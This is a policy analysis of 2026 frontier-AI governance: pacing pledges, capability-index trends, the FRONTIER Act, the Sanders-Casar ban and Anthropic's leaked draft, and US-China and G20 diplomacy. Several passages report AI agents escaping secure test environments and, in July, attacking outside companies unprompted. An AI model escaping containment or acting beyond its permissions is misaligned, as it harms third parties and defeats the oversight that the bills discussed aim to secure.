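ABC News reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models in the eleven days between Amodei's essay and the UN meeting. The releases show how little the word "pacing" ruled out, but they don't prove bad faith. Amodei had never proposed to stop releases, and the companies had probably finished most of the work before September.

On 26 September Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing some training for a second time after its agents again escaped from a secure test environment. Like the July pause, this did interrupt development, but a security failure caused it. OpenAI's promise to slow down when it saw a threat may have made the decision easier, but there is no evidence that the letter or the essay did.

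The best available measure of overall progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from the results of many tests. The highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) found this was above the earlier trend. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would take about four months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched the new record by 17 November.

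The index therefore shows no slowdown in the autumn, and the company whose leader had called for one set the record. But it is too early to say that the call failed. A model released in November depends largely on decisions made before September, and the index covers only models that outsiders can test. Any slowdown in the companies' research after the essay would appear in the releases of 2027.

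There is also no sign that the companies have agreed to limit training or capabilities, the part of Amodei's plan that would have slowed them down. By November, the subscribers who sued over a slowdown in September had better models than before. The lawsuit gives the companies a reason not to try to agree on a limit, and the administration has refused to help.

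## The 2026 contest over a federal AI law

By autumn 2026, many of the people most worried about frontier AI agreed that Congress should regulate it but disagreed on what the law should say. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. On 16 September, 20 organisations sent Senate leaders a list of minimum conditions, and the act clearly failed to meet one of them. A week later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. In October, Politico published a draft law that Anthropic had been privately showing to members of Congress.

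Sanders and Casar want to stop companies from building the most advanced AI. The table compares the other three proposals, which would let companies continue.

| | FRONTIER Act | September letter | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | A new Commerce Department office sets minimum requirements for companies' safety plans | The government | Companies write their own safety plans, and Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |
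| Independent audits | Compulsory, with government licences for those who assess the largest companies | Compulsory | Compulsory, but evaluators certify themselves |
| When government may stop a model | When the commerce secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | No specific demand | When Commerce convinces a federal court of an imminent risk |
| State laws on frontier safety | Federal law overrides them | States keep them and may go further | Federal law overrides them |
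| Who backs it | Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it | 20 organisations and five individuals | Anthropic |

### How the FRONTIER Act would work

In June, Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far. On 23 July, they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that grew out of the draft, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

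The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. A company's duties grow with its size. One that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and had revenue above $50 million in that time, must publish and follow a safety plan and hire an outside auditor every year. The state laws impose their full duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million a year, so the federal act would also cover a well-funded start-up with very little revenue.

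Companies with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months, covering both what a company releases and how it uses its models internally. It would also judge whether the company's plan is good enough, while Illinois's auditors will check only whether a company follows its own plan.

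The act treats a company's precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, with both weighted by probability and size. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model could pass. This kind of test is common for drugs and bridges, but it works badly for extinction because the result depends almost entirely on the value a verifier puts on human survival. Katja Grace's models of an AI race had the same problem.

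An aide to Trahan told Transformer in June that the final bill would make companies do whatever their verifiers thought necessary, but the July text is weaker. A company has 14 days to tell its verifier how it is responding to any recommendations, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether the response is adequate. Commerce could write rules that require some corrections, but the act itself sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation.

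Supporters like the act's flexibility. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises it for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, points out that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed in practice. The threat of revocation gives verifiers a reason to be strict, although the government might discover the failure only after an accident. The act also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, which removes another reason to be careful.

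The act is less flexible about which companies it covers. Commerce may raise the thresholds for computing power and spending but may not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

### The power to stop a model

The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier who thinks a model poses such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the secretary.

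The secretary can begin with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this step if there is no time. After receiving the order, the company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has another 30 days to decide the case. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it by making a new finding.

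Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A company that broke either kind of order would face a fine of up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

No state law contains a power like this. If a secretary used it, the act would reach the highest of the four levels of result, a measured change in how a company develops AI. But the power would belong to one political appointee, who could also use it against a company that had annoyed the president. The act limits this danger by requiring written reasons and notice to Congress within three days, but a company could still lose more than six weeks before it reached a court.

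The act's ordinary fines are large too. A company that breaks its safety plan or refuses its verifier access could owe up to $1 million a day, or $365 million for a year. The state laws cap fines at $1 million to $3 million per violation. In the two-company game, fines as large as the act's might change some companies' behaviour if the companies expect the government to collect them.

That depends on a new office, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for doing too little to set it up. Under the bill, the commerce secretary must appoint an under secretary for AI security, who must write a long list of rules within 180 days, but there is no budget beyond the fees for registering developers. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. The sponsors may intend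 to fund the work through another part of their original package, but the act on its own would be hard to implement.

### What happens to the state laws

The act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets, which suggests that "new" duties include those in laws already in force. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce laws that do not single out AI developers.

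Critics of the June draft got part of what they wanted. That draft would have overridden all state laws on the "development" of AI models, which Transformer said might include some child-safety laws. The July version is much narrower, but its override has no end date, whereas the June override would have lasted three years.

The act partly addresses the worry that a hostile administration would override state laws and then neglect the federal ones. State attorneys general could ask to receive companies' safety reports and could sue for most of the act's fines, but they could not issue emergency orders. The timing also favours the companies, because the override would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, while they would have a year to publish their safety plans. The largest companies would not need a verifier until a year after Commerce licensed the first one, so they would never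 need one if Commerce never licensed any.

The September letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), takes a firmer position on state laws. ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI, which had both opposed the June draft, signed it along with Encode, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Future of Life Institute and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Individual signatories included Alex Bores and Malo Bourgon of MIRI.

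The letter's signatories tell Senate leaders that advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". They ask for binding standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and a federal minimum that states may exceed. The FRONTIER Act largely meets the first two demands but contradicts the third. The signatories also warn Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones, but this is a poor argument against this act, because its audits and fines are stronger than any state's.

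Their better argument is that rules that are strong in 2026 may be weak by 2028, and that a state can often act while Congress is stuck. Anton Leicht replied in June that passing the Obernolte and Trahan bill would start building the federal expertise that any stronger law needs, and that waiting for a better Congress would waste time. His case is stronger if dangerous systems are only a year or two away, because a state legislature could not order an imminent shutdown under present law. But the sponsors could meet much of the objection by delaying the override until Commerce had licensed its verifiers.

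The letter contains no demand about when the government should stop a model and no mention of a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute and Bourgon want much more than the letter requests, so it probably includes only what all the signatories could accept.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported the bill's announcement on 23 September, the day Amodei and Altman spoke to the UN Security Council. According to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a seat in the Cabinet, to police the industry. It would also pause advanced AI development until federal safeguards were in place.

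The pause matters more in the short term than the ban because it would affect models that companies are training now. Under this bill, a company would have to wait until the government had put safeguards in place, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets it continue until the secretary finds an imminent risk.

The arguments over who pays an auditor and which state laws stay in force therefore matter less for this bill than for the other proposals. The new department would still need inspectors to decide when a system in training is approaching superintelligence. The bill would also bind only companies the US can regulate, so Sanders also wants a treaty with China.

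The bill's supporters are mostly on the left. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, quoted Sanders as saying six weeks before the midterm elections that candidates "have got to start talking about it now". The bill would create a large new department, so it is unlikely to win over followers of Steve Bannon, who would rather see Trump act by executive power.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

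Anthropic based its draft on the policy framework it published in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* described that framework as an attempt to set the terms of a debate that was moving ahead without the company. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk.

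After Politico published the draft on 16 October, a spokesperson said its proposals were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the frontier companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

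Commerce could not then stop the model itself but would have to ask the federal district court in Washington, as 陈 (2026) explains in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, an analysis for the Chinese outlet Huxiu. Companies would have 15 days to report serious incidents, the same as California's present deadline. The draft would override the rules in New York and Illinois, which have chosen 72 hours.

### Fifty people or $1 billion

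The court could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. In either case, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

A model that could help criminals shut down a city's hospitals and endanger hundreds of patients would meet the draft's test if the attack was imminent, even if it caused only $100 million in damage. A model likely to cause $900 million in damage without hurting anyone would not meet the test. Neither would a model that helped someone make a chemical weapon, because the draft's list of causes includes biological weapons but not chemical ones. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures but also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some serious crimes that AI commits without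 human oversight.

陈 observes that no AI safety incident made public so far would have reached the threshold. That is true if only actual harm counts, since the July breach injured nobody and cost little. But the test concerns harm that could happen, so a court would not have to wait for 50 casualties. Commerce might have argued that the agents behind the breach could have done far more damage.

Timing is the bigger obstacle. The damage that Amodei warned of in September would be hundreds of times the draft's threshold, but a judge could easily decide that a danger six to twelve months away is not imminent. In that case, Anthropic's bill might have prevented the government from acting on a warning by Anthropic's chief executive. The FRONTIER Act gives the government a little more room because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the risk has to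 be close but the disaster itself may be further off.

### Why safety advocates objected

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. Bores also criticised the draft, and Nathan Calvin of Encode said it made him "viscerally angry".

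They objected most to the court's role, because a judge would decide every question without giving special weight to the views of Commerce or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but Calvin noted that the draft did not mention the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would bar other federal agencies from suspending a model, and state legislatures and courts from doing so because of catastrophic risk.

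The FRONTIER Act would also bar every federal official except the commerce secretary, even the president, from stopping a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The important difference from Anthropic's draft is that the act gives the secretary a quick way to intervene.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that anyone could certify themselves as an evaluator. He expected evaluators to compete by offering companies the cheapest and "least bothersome audits". The FRONTIER Act would also let companies choose their own verifiers, but a verifier that was too lenient could lose its licence. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, thought a law overriding state rules should at least let the federal rules evolve. Under Anthropic's draft, only Congress could strengthen them.

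Hashim thought the draft had good rules on company security, and that it dealt with models that escape containment and with automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act did. But the draft's grounds for blocking a model did not include automated research, which was one of the four dangers Amodei had cited in June when he wanted governments to have that power.

The draft is also hard to reconcile with another position Anthropic took in June, that state rules should stay unless Congress passed something at least as strict as the company's own proposal (Quartz, 2026). The draft was stricter than state law in some ways, since no state can ask a court to block a model on these grounds, but weaker in others, such as its deadline for reporting incidents, which was looser than those in New York and Illinois.

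### How Anthropic answered

*Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as "on the defensive". Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied within days that the draft turned ideas from the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Amodei's September ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law.

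Cimino conceded most on state laws. He said the wording was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would rewrite it so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He defended the use of courts on the grounds that the power to halt a model was substantial and officials could abuse it, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody could use the power. He added that the 50-person and $1 billion figures came from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them.

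These answers did not satisfy the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who responded in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino had compared the court procedure with the emergency powers in workplace and chemical safety law. Mowshowitz replied that those laws deal with ordinary dangers, where weighing costs against benefits makes sense, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He concluded that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. This is a good argument against Anthropic's procedure, but it also counts against the FRONTIER Act's main safety test, which weighs benefits against catastrophic risk.

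Anthropic had reason to fear an official with that power. The Pentagon had already blacklisted it, and Mowshowitz says the government used a takedown power against its model Fable 5 without any proper procedure, damaging relations with American allies. He concludes that a formal power with quick court review would be safer for everyone. That seems a better compromise than either text, because it would let Commerce act immediately, as the FRONTIER Act does, without making a company wait up to 45 days for a judge.

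The dispute also offers some evidence that the safety groups are independent of Anthropic, although opponents often treat the movement as an arm of the company. Anthropic had helped to fund Public First, a political network with ties to ARI. Yet Anthropic's draft contradicted the letter ARI had signed a month earlier, and some of the harshest criticism came from Encode and from Bores, whom Public First had supported in his primary.

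### Amodei's second appeal to Congress

On 30 November, Amodei again urged Congress to regulate AI in a sequel to his September essay. He proposed five kinds of regulation for all frontier companies and pointed out that Anthropic had already adopted some of them voluntarily, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), an article in the conservative magazine National Review. Terry reported that Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

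Critics on the left said Amodei had not gone far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that he was now proposing legislation to slow the development of advanced AI, but that safety experts thought it would still allow dangerous progress. Casar responded, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control."

Amodei's new plan addressed pacing, which the October draft had not, and this moved him some way towards his critics. But a moderate bill needs votes from people who would prefer something else, and the October leak had made it harder for safety groups to trust Anthropic's legal drafting. Any group that endorsed the new plan would want to know exactly when the government could stop a model and who would decide.

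### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals has become law. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page showed the bill, H.R. 9925, waiting in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that AI bills were still in committee while members planned for the new Congress in January. Bills not passed by then expire, so Obernolte and Trahan, like Sanders and Casar, will probably have to reintroduce theirs. Anthropic's text was still a discussion draft when the company promised to revise it.

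House Democrats signalled that they would strongly oppose the June draft, partly because they did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterms. Republican leaders in the House were reportedly sceptical too. Many safety groups thought the draft restricted the states too much, while some senior Republicans wanted tighter restrictions. The Democrats have since won control of Congress and no longer have that electoral reason to refuse a deal, but they may prefer to write their own bill.

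The White House has chosen voluntary measures. Trump pulled an executive order at the last minute in May, but senior officials revived it and he signed it in June. Under the order, companies can let the government test frontier models and see some of them early. OpenAI promised to comply. It also told Congress that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation should conduct mandatory evaluations of the most capable models but have no power to approve or block them. OpenAI's proposal would give the government more information than it has now, but no more ability to act on it than the state laws provide.

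On the four-level scale, the bills have reached public attention. The executive order and OpenAI's promise are public commitments, but Transformer credited the order to officials inside the administration, including the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The safety groups can more confidently claim credit for Anthropic's public commitment to rewrite its draft, which came within days of their criticism. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported that the company's head of federal affairs answered their complaints point by point.

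In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cited, 91 per cent of Americans said the US should set safety guardrails for AI, and 74 per cent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. These results are too general to show whether Americans would want the Commerce Department or a judge to stop a dangerous model, and supporters of all four proposals could cite them.

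## Governments acting together, from Bletchley to the Manchester Compact

American law binds only the companies the US can regulate, so many people who want limits on frontier AI also want governments to act together. Governments first tried this in November 2023, when Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Safety got less attention at later summits. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to talk about the risks of AI, and on 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact.

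### How researchers and advisers shaped Bletchley

In April 2023 the technology investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times arguing that companies must slow the race to "God-like AI". Two months later the British government chose him to run a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI.

On 24 May Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, and the statement issued afterwards listed "existential threats" among the risks of AI. The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction six days later, and on 7 June Sunak announced the summit. He put Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a diplomat, in charge of preparing it. Meanwhile, Hogarth recruited researchers to the taskforce. Yoshua Bengio joined its advisory board, and David Krueger, who had suggested keeping the extinction statement to one sentence, helped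 plan the taskforce's research.

Researchers can fairly claim to have shaped the summit, because several of them worked for the government that organised it, but it is less certain that they caused it. Sunak had met the company leaders before the extinction statement came out, and he also hoped to make Britain a centre of the AI industry. More than 100 organisations, including the Trades Union Congress, complained that the summit gave big technology companies too much influence and marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

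The EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They promised to identify the risks they had in common, study them together, develop their own policies in response and meet again, but not to pass laws, test models or slow AI development.

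The next day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU went further, agreeing with leading AI companies that governments should help test frontier models before and after release. China did not join this agreement. The testing was voluntary, and some companies were slow to cooperate. About 16 months after the agreement, Google failed to give Britain's institute early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a failure that PauseAI UK publicised in 2025.

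### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and a Chinese developer, Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a plan explaining how it would measure severe risks and at what point a risk would become intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that point.

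As written, this was a promise to pause, more than the staff who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for in 2026. But each company chose its own threshold and judged for itself whether a model had crossed it. The promise also did not depend on what rivals did, so a company that kept it could slow down alone, the worst outcome for either player in the two-company game. TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to stop training if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic reasoned that stopping while competitors carried on would not help anyone.

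Companies have done better at keeping their promise to publish plans. Four more signed after the Seoul summit, and the evaluator METR found in 2025 that 12 of the 20 signatories had published plans. California's SB 53 has since required large developers to publish similar plans, though it does not require anyone to stop development.

France hosted the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and made investment and public benefit its main themes. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The US and Britain declined. Vance had warned against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text gave too little practical clarity about global governance and did not adequately address national security.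 Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

The US and Britain returned for the Delhi summit in February 2026 and, with China, were among almost 90 countries and international organisations that endorsed its declaration. The declaration was entirely voluntary and dealt mainly with access to AI and its economic benefits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the US totally rejected global governance of AI. His government still endorsed the declaration, which suggests that it required little.

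### The institutes and the safety report

Britain turned Hogarth's taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the time of Bletchley, and the US announced its own institute the same week. A year later, ten members formed an international network: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the US. Its members have tested models together, partly to check whether different countries get the same results from the same test. If the results differed, a state could dismiss another's finding that a model was dangerous.

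The network has survived, but it and some of its members have dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The lack of legal power matters more than the new names, since neither the British nor the American body can block a model. China has never been a member of the network.

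Britain's institute has nevertheless gained influence at home. It briefed Burnham before the November announcement, and he asked it to publish its advice. The institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Its staff are civil servants, which makes its warnings harder for a minister to dismiss than a campaign group's.

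The other lasting product of Bletchley is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Experts nominated by about 30 countries and several international bodies advise on it. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Like the UN's climate science reports, it summarises the evidence but does not recommend policies. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt rules that turn out to be unnecessary, while those that wait for proof may act too late.

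The report helps governments with different policies start from the same facts, but it cannot make them act on those facts. The US, which has the most frontier developers, supported the first edition but declined to back the second, according to TIME.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026

The US and China both attended Bletchley, but each has tended to blame the other for the lack of progress since. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), published a week before Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, summed up the position: "They each see the other as the problem."

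The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, held preliminary discussions on AI with China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, at trade talks in New York on 20 September. The US proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent*. It kept its chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. China's commerce ministry later described these talks as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

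Xi and Donald Trump met on 24 September. Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had written earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took to mean that he still opposed restrictions. The two governments then announced two things:

- a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of the technology
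- a channel for telling each other about AI incidents

The White House called the first of these the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the governments agreed to discuss AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything, although they may do so. They may not have agreed on the name either. The White House said both sides would use the new term, but ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese government statement that refers to "AI" throughout.

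In July, OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies without anyone telling them to. If a similar swarm got into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the American government, and a quick message through the incident channel could stop them from retaliating. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The comparison also shows the channel's limits, since the two sides did not agree to cap their long-range missiles until 1972, nine years after the hotline opened.

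### What they left out

Neither government agreed to slow AI development, test models to a common standard or let the other check what its companies were doing. They also did not define an incident or say what each side would have to report. Kratsios warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

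Analysts who spoke to ABC News thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the United States and China both wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had also "professed the value of AI for global competition" (ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the slightly more hopeful view that the summit had produced no breakthroughs but had set up working groups that could keep disputes from worsening.

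*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, draws on conversations with people close to the talks. One of them said the September meeting had been too rushed for details, so the two sides would take up specific problems in November. The commentary suggests that they first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would happen to a government that failed to report one. The commentary also calls for more countries to have a say.

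The suggestion about failing to report is the most important, because a government may be reluctant to admit that its companies have lost control of a model. Reporting would also give a rival information about its most advanced systems, and perhaps about its own hacking tools. A channel that relies entirely on goodwill is least likely to work when an incident is embarrassing. A penalty would help only if the other side could learn of the incident independently.

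### Did the November exchange take place?

The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would be in November. It is unclear whether that round took place.

On 10 November the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the United States and China had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, and called the matter "a work in progress" (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)). In a speech that week, Bessent said the dialogue would let each side share its methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that it included no commitment to slow development. A week later the talks were still due, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert,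 according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but said "we didn't get into the definition". The same day he said he would not allow strong regulations to "control and suppress" the technology. His government had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China three days earlier, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips was unresolved.

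Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi wanted closer coordination on AI safety, but did not mention a round of the dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for that month. The writer, Gilad Abiri, thought the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

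The governments may have met privately in the last week of November, or they may count Rubio's technical talks or the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange. Even if one of these is true, they published no definition of an incident in two months of contact. On the four-level scale, the dialogue and the channel are public commitments, and the two countries have not yet shown that they are keeping them.

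It is also hard to credit the campaigners with much of this. Bessent proposed the alert system eight days after Amodei's essay on pacing, during a month of public alarm about AI, so the warnings from inside the companies may have helped. But the July breach had already given both governments a reason to want such a system.

### A warning in the Communist Party's journal

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay argues that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative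 Chinese outlet.

Americans who oppose a slowdown often argue that China would never take part because its leaders do not share the fear. Party officials read *Qiushi* to learn which views the leadership finds acceptable, so an essay there suggests that a Chinese official can now raise the possibility of an intelligence explosion without risking his career, though it does not prove that Xi expects one.

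Self-interest could also explain the essay. China wants more influence over international rules for AI and objects to American chip controls, so it gains from looking like the responsible power while Trump rejects regulation. A country that is behind in a race also loses less from a slowdown. The essay would be much stronger evidence if China also gave something up, such as by letting foreign inspectors see how a leading Chinese company trains its models.

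Even so, the essay matters in the dangerous version of the two-company game, where a player should pace if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. An essay in *Qiushi* should raise an American official's estimate of the chance that China will pace a little, though probably not above one half. The essay wouldn't help if American leaders thought they were in the ordinary version of the game, where racing is the better choice whatever China does. Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins with AI wins" suggests that he sees it this way.

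### The Manchester Compact

Burnham first offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global AI agreement in September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. He gave the plan a name and some content on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human direction, which he called a "dangerous tipping point". The compact would have four parts, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

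1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves the public good, in science and medicine for example, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The second and third parts are the most practical. American state laws include similar duties, and Altman and Amodei asked the UN for something like them. An international version would extend these duties to companies elsewhere, including Chinese ones if China agreed.

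The first part could be the weakest or the strongest of the four, depending on how seriously governments take it. Any country could sign it as a general aim. But if the compact required developers to prove that people could control a system before building it, the effect would be close to the conditional prohibition in the 2025 superintelligence statement, because Britain's own institute has said that nobody can show that present safety methods will work on more powerful systems. Burnham has not proposed such a requirement. His four parts also include no limit on the pace of development, although his warning was about that pace.

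Burnham seems to have listened mainly to advisers and companies. He spoke to Amodei and Hassabis two days before the announcement and planned to speak to Altman. ControlAI can claim some influence, because the parliamentarians' letter of 11 September reached him shortly before he first proposed using the G20 presidency in this way. But they had wanted a ban on superintelligence, and he offered a much milder agreement. He intends to seek international agreement before introducing a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

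### Can the G20 agree to it?

The G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, includes both the US and China, so an agreement there would cover nearly all frontier developers. As chair, Britain can set the agenda and draft the texts, but the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding.

The US is hosting the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in December 2026. An American official has said Washington will press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026). Burnham's plan may be designed to avoid that objection. It relies on independent experts and on Britain's existing institute. He has offered the institute to other countries, and it plans to publish proposed international standards before the summit. But a government that rejects global governance in principle could also object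 to common standards.

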